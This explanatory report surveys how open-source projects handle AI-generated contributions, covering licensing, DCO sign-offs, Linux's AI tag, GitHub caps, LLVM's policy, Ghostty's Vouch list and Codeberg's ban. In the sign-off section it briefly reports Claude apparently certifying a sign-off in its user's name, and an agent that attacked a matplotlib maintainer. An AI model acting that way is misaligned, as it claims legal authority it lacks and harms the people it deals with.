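If the rewrite is independent, Blanchard does not have to credit the earlier contributors under their licence, although their work established what the library should do. The new code also benefited from chardet's reputation because Blanchard kept the name. Corbet thinks the same code would have caused much less fuss as a new library with a name like "detectchar". Pilgrim's complaint was about the licence, but anyone who contributed for recognition has a further reason to object.

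The method would also work on other people's projects. Corbet warns that if telling an LLM to rewrite code is enough to remove copyleft, the future of copyleft looks dim and other licences could be at risk too. Willison expects lawsuits once companies see their own commercial code threatened in the same way.

### What a contributor's name tells an employer

Most contributors care more about getting credit for their own changes than about licence notices. In 2002 the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that programmers contribute to open source partly to show employers what they can do. Anyone can claim to be a good programmer on a CV, but an employer can look at public code. Such a record is informative only if it is harder for weak programmers to build than for strong ones.

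Neil calls successful contributions "a kind of currency". GitHub puts contributors' pictures on a project's page, shows their activity to their followers and counts their daily contributions on their profiles. Recruiters use these signs to find and screen candidates.

An invented example shows what happens when a record of contributions becomes easy to build. Suppose 1,000 people apply for programming jobs, 200 of them are strong programmers, and everyone with a record got it by sending four pull requests to well-known projects.

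| | Before coding agents | With coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants with a record | 100 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Weaker applicants with a record | 20 of 800 | 450 of 800 |
| Share of people with a record who are strong | 83% | 25% |
| Pull requests they sent | 480 | 2,400 |

Before agents, an employer who interviewed only people with a record would mostly meet strong programmers. With agents, a quarter of those people are strong, little better than the 20% an employer would get by choosing at random. Strong programmers also lose because their record no longer sets them apart, and some may send even more pull requests to stand out. Maintainers, who aren't hiring anyone, have five times as many pull requests to review.

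Once employers noticed, they would ignore these records and people would have less reason to build them, but that could take a long time. A generated request takes its sender a few minutes, so it may seem worthwhile even if only a few recruiters still count contributions. Recruiters also have a reason to keep counting, since it is much easier than reading code. Maintainers could keep the record meaningful by merging only work that shows real skill, but then they would be assessing developers for employers without pay.

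In a post of 30 June 2026, Neil, a maintainer, describes refusing to do this. A contributor had sent three pull requests in which Claude had corrected spelling and grammar in the code's comments. The corrections were right and harmless, but Neil wondered why anyone would choose them over everything else in the code that needed doing. Neil decided that the requests "weren't about our project at all" and closed all three without comment, because Neil didn't want the list of contributors to become a reward for asking an AI to fix typos.

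By closing the requests, the project lost three small improvements but avoided encouraging more such requests. But Neil's approach would treat a sincere beginner the same way. Someone who chose a typo as a manageable first task would have a correct fix closed and never learn why.

People can also earn credit by reporting security problems. A CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, traditionally names the person who reported the problem. Neil says all the reports the project has received recently were obviously AI-generated, and wonders whether the senders care about the fixes or want easy credit. The project now sometimes declines to issue a CVE for a minor problem.

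### How good the evidence on motives is

Neil inferred the contributor's motive. The account had been almost inactive from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier, and its owner had no known connection with the project. Those facts fit someone looking for a job, but also someone trying out Claude after years away from programming. Neil doesn't mention asking the contributor, and attributes a general suspicion of such contributors to "the cynical part of me".

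Afroz and colleagues found the same suspicion when they sorted 205 passages from Reddit, blogs and a mailing list for mentors into themes. Nineteen passages were about incentives, including paid bounties and CVs. One writer said that a tough job market gives people an incentive to "farm GitHub contributions for resumes". Another warned that some people were building realistic profiles so they could later slip harmful code into projects that others depend on.

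The quoted passages describe what people think others are doing. They are good evidence that many maintainers believe contribution farming happens, but weak evidence of how common it is. Only one of the 19 passages came from the mentors' list, although mentors wrote more than half of the 77 passages about volume. In the Namur study of flagged pull requests, the typical account had sent only one. That is fewer than we would expect from farming, but the same person could have sent others that nobody flagged.

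The spam pull requests people sent to earn T-shirts during Hacktoberfest 2020 are better evidence that a small reward can produce worthless pull requests, because the reward was known and the spam surged as soon as the event began. They don't show how many people now send pull requests to help them get a job. Researchers could ask the senders, or check whether heavy contributors stop contributing after they find work.

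### Signing for code

Neil mentions in passing that Claude had also "signed off" the contributor's changes. A sign-off is a line at the end of a change's description that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives a person's name and email address. By adding it, the person agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that Linux and many other projects use. It offers three main ways to vouch for a change:

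- The person wrote at least part of it and has the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- It builds on earlier work that, to the best of the person's knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence.
- Someone else who made the same certification gave it to the person, who has not modified it.

The DCO is a promise about where code came from and whether the project may use it. It doesn't promise that the code works.

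QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, requires this certification from all contributors. If several people wrote a change, QEMU's *Code provenance* normally expects each of them to sign, unless their part was too trivial for copyright to cover. An LLM can't sign, even if it wrote most of the change.

In June 2025 QEMU's developers decided that contributors couldn't credibly sign for AI-generated code. The policy Berrangé posted said QEMU would decline any contribution believed to include or derive from AI-generated content. Contributors had to understand fully the copyright and licence status of what they sent, and the law on AI output was unsettled. The note introducing an earlier version of the policy, in the patch series *docs*, says that contributors could not credibly make the second or third certification for such code. It also suggests revisiting the question in a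 few years, when the law might be clearer.

This reason applies even to good code, because a contributor could test generated code for a week and still not know whether it repeated copyrighted work. The project left room for exceptions. In *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini says contributors could explain what they wanted to use AI for and try to agree with the project on why the certification would be credible in that case. He adds that exceptions don't "solve the AI copyright problem", and that by granting one the project only accepts a position that a reasonable contributor could hold.

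QEMU's developers revisited the question within a year. A May 2026 patch, which a Hacker News post describes as relaxing the policy, replaces the blanket refusal with an instruction to read the policy before using AI to contribute code or documentation.

Linux also uses the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) but lets people sign for AI-generated code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the sign-off themselves, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person who submits the code must review all of it, check that it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for it.

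The two projects disagreed about how much a person has to know before signing. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" supports Linux's position, since a contributor who knows of no copied source can use it honestly. But reading code carefully doesn't reveal what a model has memorised, so the signature identifies who accepted the risk but doesn't show that the risk is small. QEMU's original rule was meant to keep out all model-generated code, though it still relied on contributors' honesty.

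A sign-off is also just a line of text, and an agent can type one in its user's name, as Claude apparently did for Neil's contributor. The line is useful only if the project can reach a real person behind it. An earlier draft of QEMU's rules borrowed a requirement from Linux that contributors sign with a known identity. The anonymous operator whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh of matplotlib would not have met that requirement.

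### Why Linux dropped its AI tag

For most of 2026, Linux kernel developers also tried to record when someone had used AI. Contributors usually email their changes as patches, and those who had used an AI tool were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" line. According to kernel documentation from early in the year, the line had to name the tool and the exact version of the model.

Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement on 2 July (quoted in Pinchart's reply, *Documentation*, 2026). He said that many people didn't follow it, that the tag gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, replied in the same thread that maintainers wanted to know if someone had used an LLM, and that the tag was already useful for many patches in the areas he maintains.

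As a compromise, Christian Brauner suggested shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", which would stop it from advertising specific models. Corbet (2026) circulated the change in *coding-assistants* and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. Another developer had set up his agent to record whether it had helped with the design, the code or the tests, which would be more informative to a reviewer than a model's name.

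The shorter tag went into Linux kernel documentation, but only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes made for Linux 7.3, or about 10%, had it, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Dave Airlie, who maintains graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs. If only half of the changes involved AI, about four in five of those were untagged. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash.

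On 8 October, about 30 senior developers met in Prague and agreed to drop the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind by then. Laurent Pinchart argued that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds replied sarcastically that developers should also give up compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. He wanted contributors to understand what they submitted, whatever tools they had used to write it.

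By early November the section on the tag had disappeared from the kernel's guidance, but the rules on human sign-off remained. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to disclose which tools they used, which parts those tools affected and how they tested the result. Developers at the Prague meeting suggested putting these details in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will see them there, but the letter usually doesn't become part of the code's permanent history.

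LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that nobody will be able to tell whether an LLM introduced a serious defect. It also argues that the change could make the GPL unenforceable in the United States. The US Copyright Office doesn't recognise copyright in purely AI-generated material, and asks people who register a mixed work to identify the human contribution. LPAR argues that companies could take the code private if nobody knows which parts of Linux humans wrote.

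Dropping the tag makes little difference to either problem. Nine in ten changes didn't have one, and the tags on the rest showed only that an LLM had helped, not which lines it wrote. Linux also contains decades of code that people wrote before LLMs existed, and that code keeps its copyright even if newer code is unlabelled. LPAR has a stronger case about the long run, because copyleft works through copyright. One commenter on Corbet's chardet article noted that losing copyright would hardly matter to a project under the MIT licence, which has so few requirements, but would matter a great deal to one under the GPL.

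### Who takes the blame

The anonymous essay predicts that the human who has the final say over AI's work will become an "accountability sink". The engineer will officially oversee the AI, but their real job will be to take the blame for its mistakes. The essay takes the phrase from a post by Cory Doctorow, but Dan Davies coined it in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024).

The description fits someone who has to approve more work than they can check. The programmers whose chief technology officer wanted twice as many merged pull requests were close to this position. They might fall behind the target if they refused to approve anything they hadn't read properly, but they could be blamed for a failure if they approved everything.

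A volunteer maintainer has no target to meet and can close the pull request. Neil closed three correct ones without giving a reason. Open-source licences such as MIT also disclaim any warranty, so users have little legal basis to complain if the software fails. The essay's prediction is therefore too broad.

But users can blame a maintainer without having a legal claim. If a merged patch breaks thousands of programs, they will complain to the project, and the person who sent the patch may no longer be involved. Maintainers can also be blamed for closing a pull request, as Shambaugh was. Andrew Lamb says maintainers increasingly merge patches because a coding agent approved them. A maintainer who does this becomes an accountability sink, even though no employer assigned them that role.

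The Linux kernel is closer to the essay's picture than most hobby projects, since many of its developers are paid and AI now helps both write and review patches, though a human still signs them. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that a bot called Sashiko reviews code and that developers have secured a budget to run several leading models, including Meta's, on each patch.

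The kernel's rules, though, give the main responsibility to the person who submits the code rather than the maintainer who receives it. That is fairer than the arrangement the essay warns of, because the submitter chose to use the AI and knows what they checked. Maintainers can reject a patch without a detailed review if its author can't explain it. The rule works less well when a stranger signs, gets a patch merged and never answers another email, because someone else then has to fix the code, even though the signature identifies who was responsible.

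## Limits, bans and trust lists: how projects restrict contributions

Many projects now set conditions that contributors must meet before anyone reads their code, because a signature can't make a stranger come back to repair a patch. Projects may check how many pull requests a contributor has open, whether they understand the change, whether a maintainer trusts them, or whether a model wrote the code. Some projects accept no outside code at all. Maintainers mostly want to know whether a change is worth the time it takes to review, and few of these checks measure that directly. Each check lets through some bad pull requests and turns away some people whose work the project would have merged.

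### A cap on open pull requests

On 17 June 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers limit how many pull requests one person can have open in a repository at a time. The limit applies to people without write access, which is the right to change the project's code directly. Anyone who reaches it has to close a request, or wait for a maintainer to merge one, before opening another. According to GitHub, drafts don't count, and maintainers can put trusted contributors on a bypass list without giving them write access. Requests that someone opens through a coding agent count toward that person's limit.

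GitHub added several related controls during the year:

| Date in 2026 | What projects could now do |
|---|---|
| 13 February | Turn off pull requests, or accept them only from people with write access |
| 17 June | Cap the number of pull requests each outsider has open |
| 29 June | Accept issues only from people with write access |
| 3 August | Also accept issues from people with the "triage" role |
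| 6 August | Set the cap for all of an organisation's repositories at once |
| 28 October | Exempt some people from the cap automatically |

There is little evidence yet of how well the cap works. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes three maintainers who like it. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, says it has made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says enthusiastic users had been sending many requests that needed almost identical reviews, and that the cap limits them to a number the project can handle. But GitHub chose these comments to promote its own feature and gives no before-and-after figures for any project's backlog.

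The cap should work well against one person who sends a burst of requests, as happened at DataFusion. It can do much less about many separate senders, such as the 256 people who sent 291 flagged requests to click. Even a limit of one request per person, ever, would have blocked only 35 of those, or 12%. A cap on open requests would have blocked fewer, because a sender can open another as soon as a maintainer closes the last one. GitHub acknowledges that the cap does not stop someone from opening requests on hundreds of repositories, and is exploring limits across projects.

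The cap on open pull requests wrongly blocks productive contributors who don't have write access. If someone has three good fixes waiting at a project that takes months to review pull requests, the cap blocks their fourth because the maintainers are slow. A maintainer can add the contributor to the bypass list, but only after noticing them.

*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes the October change, which automates some of this. Projects can exempt people whose accounts have reached a minimum age in days, or who have had a minimum number of requests merged in that repository. Account age is a poor sign of quality. An age test would have exempted the person whose Claude-written spelling corrections Neil rejected, because their account dated from 2018 or earlier, but it would not exempt a student who joined GitHub last week.

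This is less unfair to newcomers than it sounds, because people who fail the test can still open pull requests up to the limit, and few beginners need more than two or three open at once. The other exemption is more informative because it relies on the project's own earlier decisions, but it gives people a reason to send trivial fixes first.

### Accepting code only from insiders

The settings that GitHub (2026) introduced in February go further. If a project turns pull requests off, the whole tab disappears, including existing requests and their discussions. GitHub recommends this mainly for copies of projects hosted elsewhere and for code owners want to publish without managing contributions. If a project restricts pull requests instead, everyone can still read and comment on them, but only collaborators with write access can open new ones.

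Both settings block all pull requests from strangers, including good ones. To let a trusted outsider propose changes under the restricted setting, the project has to give that person write access, which is much more power than they need. Maintainers who want fewer bad patches may not want more people to be able to change the code.

Since 29 June, projects have been able to restrict issues in the same way (GitHub, 2026). That shuts out people who don't write code, because issues are their main way to report a problem, as Chiang points out. When Ruiz closed tldraw to outside code, he still wanted outsiders to report bugs and discuss designs. A project that restricts both code and issues loses much of that input. GitHub now lets people with the triage role, who help sort incoming reports, open issues without write access (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026), but the restriction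 still applies to ordinary users.

### Asking for a human in the loop

LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, still accepts pull requests but sets conditions for the people who send them. Its developers had managed without a formal rule against nuisance contributions until such contributions increased during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great* dates the policy to January 2026.

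LLVM's current policy lets contributors use any tools they like, but they must read and review everything an LLM produces before asking anyone else to. They must also be able to answer questions about it and label contributions that contain a substantial amount of generated content. The label is meant to help reviewers, not to record which parts of LLVM a model wrote. The same rules cover design proposals, bug reports and comments.

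LLVM forbids two uses of AI outright. Agents can't act in the project's spaces without human approval, which rules out the @claude agent on GitHub and automatic reviewers that post unchecked comments. The one exception is a bot that maintains some of LLVM's build files. And nobody can use AI tools to fix a "good first issue".

The policy's central idea comes from Eghbal, who calls a contribution "extractive" when the work of reviewing and merging it outweighs the benefit to the project's developers. LLVM therefore asks whether a change would be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. Caps and account-age rules only approximate this test. Reviewers can apply it without proving who wrote the code, and contributors can improve their chances by making the change smaller or providing better evidence. One of the policy's examples is a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a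 program that checks whether a compiler's changes to code preserve its meaning.

If a maintainer thinks a pull request breaks the rules, they paste a standard reply asking the sender to justify it. They can also label it "extractive" so that other reviewers give it less time. If the sender doesn't improve the request, moderators can lock the conversation. This takes a maintainer less effort than writing a detailed refusal, but somebody still has to read enough of each request to judge it.

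Contributors to the programming language Mojo debated that burden in the forum thread *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*. One had used AI to add functions that capitalise text, without knowing about an earlier discussion of why this is hard. The functions handled only the basic Latin alphabet, while the full rules for the world's scripts are complicated and change every year. He argued that whether he had spent an hour writing the code himself or five minutes checking an AI's version, the maintainers would have had to review and reject it. He wrote that a human in the loop "doesn't remove that burden". He proposed an AI tool that would search past discussions before anyone started writing code.

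Another contributor answered that writing the code by hand would have taught him about the problem, because he would have started with how Mojo converts text to capitals and discovered the complications from that code. On this view, a contributor can read every line of a patch and still not know enough to realize they shouldn't send it. The proposed search tool, which the sender would pay to run, might supply some of that knowledge, but it can only find reasons that somebody wrote down.

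One participant in the thread thought that calling a newcomer's contribution "extractive", LLVM's term, would probably drive them away, and worried that maintainers would use the rule too often if it became their only defence against large generated patches. LLVM tries to soften this by greeting new contributors automatically, advising them to start with small changes they fully understand, and encouraging maintainers to help them. Critics inside LLVM had the opposite concern. DevClass quotes one who thought that an overly permissive policy "betrays the duty of care we have to our users".

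Other projects have adopted LLVM's approach, and webpack's *AI Usage Policy* uses much of the same wording. But the labels may be unreliable. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed disclosure in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs* (2026), for a project that writes computer-checked proofs about prime numbers. He wanted contributors to say which proofs were partly AI-generated, but expected that people would find it "all too easy to forget". A missing label may mean that the author forgot, which is one reason to judge people by their answers instead.

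### Ghostty's move to a trust list

Mitchell Hashimoto maintains Ghostty, a terminal program, in his free time. He first asked contributors how they had written their code, and within about six months he was asking who they were.

Mitchell Hashimoto began in August 2025 by requiring contributors to Ghostty to disclose AI use. According to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, he used to get one bad pull request every six months and was now getting one every other week. He likes to coach inexperienced contributors until their patch is ready, but didn't want to put in that effort if his advice would only go to an AI. Within weeks, about half of Ghostty's pull requests included a disclosure, compared with about 14% of the flagged requests in the Namur study. This suggests that many people will disclose AI use if a project asks, though it's unclear how many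 of the other half used AI without disclosing it.

Disclosure helped Hashimoto decide how much attention to give a pull request, but it did not reduce the number he received. On 22 January 2026 he introduced a stricter policy. In *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (mitchellh, 2026), he blamed agents for at least a tenfold rise in bad contributions. Outsiders could now submit AI-generated code only for issues the project had accepted. He would close any other AI-generated pull request at once and permanently ban anyone who sent bad AI content. He would still help junior developers who worked without AI and did their best.

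This policy depended on recognising AI-generated code, and people who hid their use of AI could get around part of it. Two weeks later Hashimoto published Vouch, a system that closes pull requests from people nobody has approved. He based it on one already in use at another project, Pi, mitchellh wrote at the launch. In the version of its contribution rules from May 2026, Ghostty applies Vouch like this:

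1. A newcomer opens a discussion that briefly describes what they want to change and why. They have to write it themselves, without AI.
2. A maintainer who approves replies "!vouch", and the newcomer's user name goes into a text file of trusted people.
3. When someone opens a pull request, a script looks for their name in the file and closes the request if it isn't there.
4. If someone repeatedly breaks the rules or sends poor work, the maintainers "denounce" them. Their name goes on a public list, and bots close anything they send to the project from then on.

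The maintainer can now turn down a bad idea after reading a paragraph. Suppose 30 strangers a week want to contribute, three of them have something useful, and a full review takes half an hour. Reviewing everything would take 15 hours. If the maintainer spends two minutes reading each introduction and picks the right three to review, the total falls to two and a half hours. The time saved depends on how well a maintainer can judge a contribution from one paragraph, and a chatbot can write a good paragraph, even though the rules forbid it.

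Vouching also keeps banned users from evading a ban just by opening a new account, because the new account has to be approved like any other.

This check let Ghostty relax its rules on AI-generated code. A March version of its *AI Usage Policy* blames "the people, not the tools" and no longer limits AI-generated code to accepted issues. Contributors must disclose AI use and be able to explain their changes without AI's help. Maintainers, many of whom use AI, are exempt because they have shown good judgement.

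The restrictions also burden honest contributors. Someone with a one-line fix has to apply and wait before sending it. People who had contributed to Ghostty before it adopted Vouch had to apply like newcomers, although the project already had evidence of their work. Requiring them to apply tests their willingness to go through the procedure more than their trustworthiness.

### When one project's judgement spreads

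Projects that use Vouch can read each other's lists, so that someone trusted by one project is automatically welcome at another (mitchellh, 2026). Denouncements can spread the same way. Each project decides whom to list, what a listing means and whose lists to trust. Hashimoto describes the system as experimental.

Sharing trust lists between projects saves contributors with a good record from having to introduce themselves at each one. It could also help with senders who spread their pull requests over hundreds of repositories, which GitHub's cap can't do. But one project may denounce people for spam and another for a few poor patches, and entries in the file don't have to include a reason.

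People also make these judgements when they are tired. Hashimoto told SpecStory about a contributor who left the community after harsh feedback on a poor pull request. Hashimoto felt bad about it and thought he would have been more patient ten years earlier, but bad requests had become so common that he now lost patience immediately. If a maintainer in that mood denounces a beginner, other projects may block the beginner without seeing the work.

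*A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by rosslazer, describes an existing program that searches GitHub for the lists and calculates a general score for each person, giving more weight to approval from repositories with many stars. The plan was to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. Hashimoto wanted each project to decide for itself, but he can't control how others combine the lists once they are public. People who want a good score will also look for the easiest ways to get one, a problem that GitHub profiles already have.

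In April, Hashimoto announced in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub* (2026) that the project would move elsewhere. The move may test how portable the system is. Any hosting site can store the list, which is a text file, but the ready-made scripts that enforce it were written for GitHub, and GitHub's own caps won't move with the project.

### Bans on AI-generated code

Outright bans are fairly rare among large projects. Chiang cites the website Open Source Says No, which tracks AI policies at projects that are widely used or have at least 5,000 stars. On 20 November 2026 it listed 221 projects, 24 of which banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accept them on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

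Some rules come close to a ban. Graphite's *AI contribution policy* lets contributors use AI to complete single lines they would have written anyway, and to generate snippets of under 40 lines that they copy in by hand. It doesn't let agents write contributions. The 40-line limit keeps people from submitting whole generated features, but reviewers can't see where a snippet came from, so they have to trust contributors to follow the rule.

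When Godot tightened its rules, some people wanted a complete ban on AI-generated code. A user in the forum thread *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies* replied that nobody could enforce one, because AI detectors are inaccurate and tend to flag code for being clean and well organised. A programmer who writes tidy code by hand would then be more likely to be flagged than one who asks a model to write untidy code.

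Disclosure rules, like bans, work only when contributors are honest. Caps and trust lists have this problem much less, because software enforces them whatever the contributor says. But a written rule gives maintainers a reason to cite when they close a pull request, as LLVM's do with their standard reply, so they can avoid arguing about one person's patch. Having no policy can also hold up work, which is partly why F-Droid's *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI*, a proposal for a catalogue of free Android apps, suggests borrowing a statement on the responsible use of AI from the Linux distribution Debian.

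Hosting sites can also ban entire projects. Members of Codeberg, a German non-profit that hosts free software, voted to exclude AI-generated projects in a ballot that ended on 22 July 2026. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reports that the motion passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions and a turnout of about 50%. The amended terms prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. Members also voted never to let Codeberg train AI models on its users' code or data.

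The ban covers what people can host on Codeberg. It doesn't prevent anyone from sending an AI-generated patch to a project that humans wrote, so it gives little direct help to a maintainer with a long queue. Its purposes are mostly different ones:

- Storage has become expensive. Codeberg used to pay about €700 for a drive that now costs €3,700, and AI-generated projects take up space and computing time.
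- The legal status of AI-generated code is unsettled, according to Linuxiac's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*.
- AI is eroding trust between contributors, a reason given in It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI*.
- Codeberg believes that LLMs endanger free software as a whole.

SourceHut, another host, announced changes to its terms in August. SourceHut (2026) complains that vibe-coded projects tend to have complicated automated tests, large codebases and frequent updates, which use up resources and can cause outages. It also complains that owners often abandon these projects soon afterwards.

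A host concerned only about cost could limit storage and computing time for everyone, which would block an enormous handwritten project but allow a small AI-generated one. Codeberg also has legal and ethical reasons that depend on who wrote the code, so it has to find that out. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, says he could no longer tell what percentage of his recent projects he wrote himself. He considers the rule vague, expects it to be hard to enforce, and thinks a stricter rule would probably be better than an unclear one. He accepts that Codeberg's members are entitled to decide this, but he wants a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral toward the software it stores, and a majority can vote to exclude projects that already depend on Codeberg.

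### Replacing strangers' patches with the project's own agents

Some companies have responded by automating the work themselves. By late June 2026, Vercel's AI SDK had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026). Vercel set up separate agents to reproduce reported bugs, write fixes and review them. A human then decides whether to merge each fix.

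This approach bases trust on the agent's record instead of the contributor's. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, says the team learns to trust an agent with a particular set of instructions after that combination has repeatedly fixed a certain kind of bug. A stranger's agent may run on the same model, but the maintainers don't know its instructions or history. Grammel suggests that other projects consider using their own agents and "not necessarily trusting the community".

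After four weeks, Vercel said the system was closing 70 to 80% of issues. The figure is hard to interpret because Vercel did not say how many of those issues the agents had solved and how many were duplicates or out of date. It also did not say how often the fixes failed later.

The maintainers of the web framework Astro use agents mainly to handle incoming issues. Fred Schott says that for five years, issues arrived faster than his team could handle them. Now, before a maintainer looks at an issue, a bot reproduces the problem, suggests a fix and asks the person who reported it to confirm that the fix works. The number of open issues has fallen considerably, and the team can set priorities each week instead of constantly trimming a backlog. Schott's newer project, Flue, goes further by turning every outside pull request into an issue or a discussion, so the contributor's code never enters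 the review queue.

Humans still choose which problems matter, write and adjust the agents' instructions, and decide what to merge. At Astro, the users who report bugs also help check the fixes. This works better for bugs than for new features, because users can confirm that a bug they reported is gone but can't decide for the project whether a feature belongs in it.

Outsiders lose the chance to have their own code accepted, and at Flue this applies to everyone. The method also takes money and engineering time. Vercel built a custom web application to run its agents, and a volunteer who can't keep up with pull requests may not have time to build something similar.

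### Which defences projects prefer

Afroz and colleagues asked maintainers what they were doing about AI-generated contributions. Interviews with 11 of them produced a list of 11 strategies. The researchers then surveyed 229 people involved in open source and asked how likely they were to adopt each one:

| Strategy | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Make automatic checks stricter | Low | 73% |
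| Close requests with obvious warning signs, without review | Low | 71% |
| Make contributors show that they understand the change | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask for the contributor's intent or get permission first | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky requests by account age, size or timing | Medium | 58% |
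| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's plan before the code | High | 43% |
| Require a verified identity or an endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share the sorting of requests among more people | High | 34% |

Average support falls as effort rises, from 69% for the three low-effort strategies to 62% for the four medium-effort ones and 41% for the four high-effort ones. The researchers rated effort themselves, based on what the interviewees told them. Small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, since chance alone could move a figure in a survey of this size by about six percentage points.

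The answers describe intentions, and nobody measured whether any of the strategies works. The researchers found respondents through their own contacts and by writing to people at the 294 popular repositories they had studied, so the results may not apply to small projects. The respondents also included contributors who don't review anything. A strategy's popularity therefore isn't evidence of its quality. The 39% for endorsement may only mean that people at most projects don't yet feel the need for something so laborious, not that Vouch is a bad idea.

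The easy methods can be blunt. "If it looks like it is AI-generated, we will just close the PR," one maintainer said in the interviews. Another project now asks people to explain what they want to fix before it considers their code, so that maintainers can refuse early. A third, which exists partly to teach people, is very lenient about AI. These differences are a good argument against one rule for all of open source.

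Afroz and colleagues warn of a "rigidity trap", in which defences that are easy to adopt protect reviewers now by narrowing the ways into a project. The project may look healthy for years while it runs out of future maintainers. The researchers compare this to protecting a website from an attack by switching it off. They prefer small tests, such as explaining which alternatives failed, that are easy for someone who has engaged with the project and tedious for someone sending patches in bulk. They admit that agents may learn to pass these tests.

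The warning is reasonable, but it is a prediction, since the study didn't follow any project from its first restriction to its decline. The study also groups together two low-effort defences that affect newcomers differently. Closing suspicious-looking requests unread shuts people out, but stricter automatic checks don't have to, because anyone can run the tests, correct the code and try again. curl's maintainers don't spend time on a pull request until it passes about 200 automatic checks, and Chiang reports that pull requests, unlike security reports, haven't been a problem there. Few small projects have so many tests, and passing them doesn't show that anyone wants the change, but curl has kept its review work manageable without closing to strangers.

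Projects could also make restrictions temporary. A maintainer who closes pull requests for three months and sets a date to reconsider gets the same relief as one who closes them indefinitely. GitHub's older interaction limits expire automatically, but the 2026 cap stays until someone changes it. Maintainers had asked for a permanent control, but a project can leave it in place long after the reason for it has gone.

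### Trusted people can do the most damage

Chiang mainly objects that these measures address the volume of contributions but not the problem of trust. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor, a hidden way in for attackers, in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A trusted maintainer of the project had planted it. The Shai-Hulud worm, malware that spread through JavaScript packages in 2025, also reached users through trusted accounts.

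None of the restrictions on strangers would have stopped these releases. GitHub's cap doesn't apply to people with write access, and Vouch approves them automatically. Requiring contributors to understand their code wouldn't have helped either, since the person behind the xz backdoor presumably understood the code well.

Hashimoto presents Vouch as a way to filter out poor work from people who don't understand the code. He didn't design it to catch spies. Approval only lets someone propose a change, and a maintainer still decides whether to merge it. With fewer worthless requests to read, reviewers might have more time to notice a malicious one.

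Chiang accepts that restrictions can hold back a flood of pull requests, but worries mainly that projects will mistake them for security. That worry is justified for shared trust lists. An attacker who spends a year being helpful at a small project could then be trusted at a larger one because the small project had approved them. The worry is also justified for the setting that accepts pull requests only from people with write access, if projects respond by giving more people that access. A project that wants protection from insiders has to limit what each of them can do alone, for example by having a second person approve every release.

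That takes more reviewers, and Chiang thinks they should come from outside the project. Projects would accept reviews of other people's changes, tests that reproduce a bug, and clear descriptions of problems as contributions in their own right. A stranger who did this well would save the maintainers time and give them better evidence of judgement than a patch an agent could have written. But spreading the work among more people was the least popular of the 11 strategies. Someone has to find volunteers with the time and expertise, and check the quality of their first reviews.
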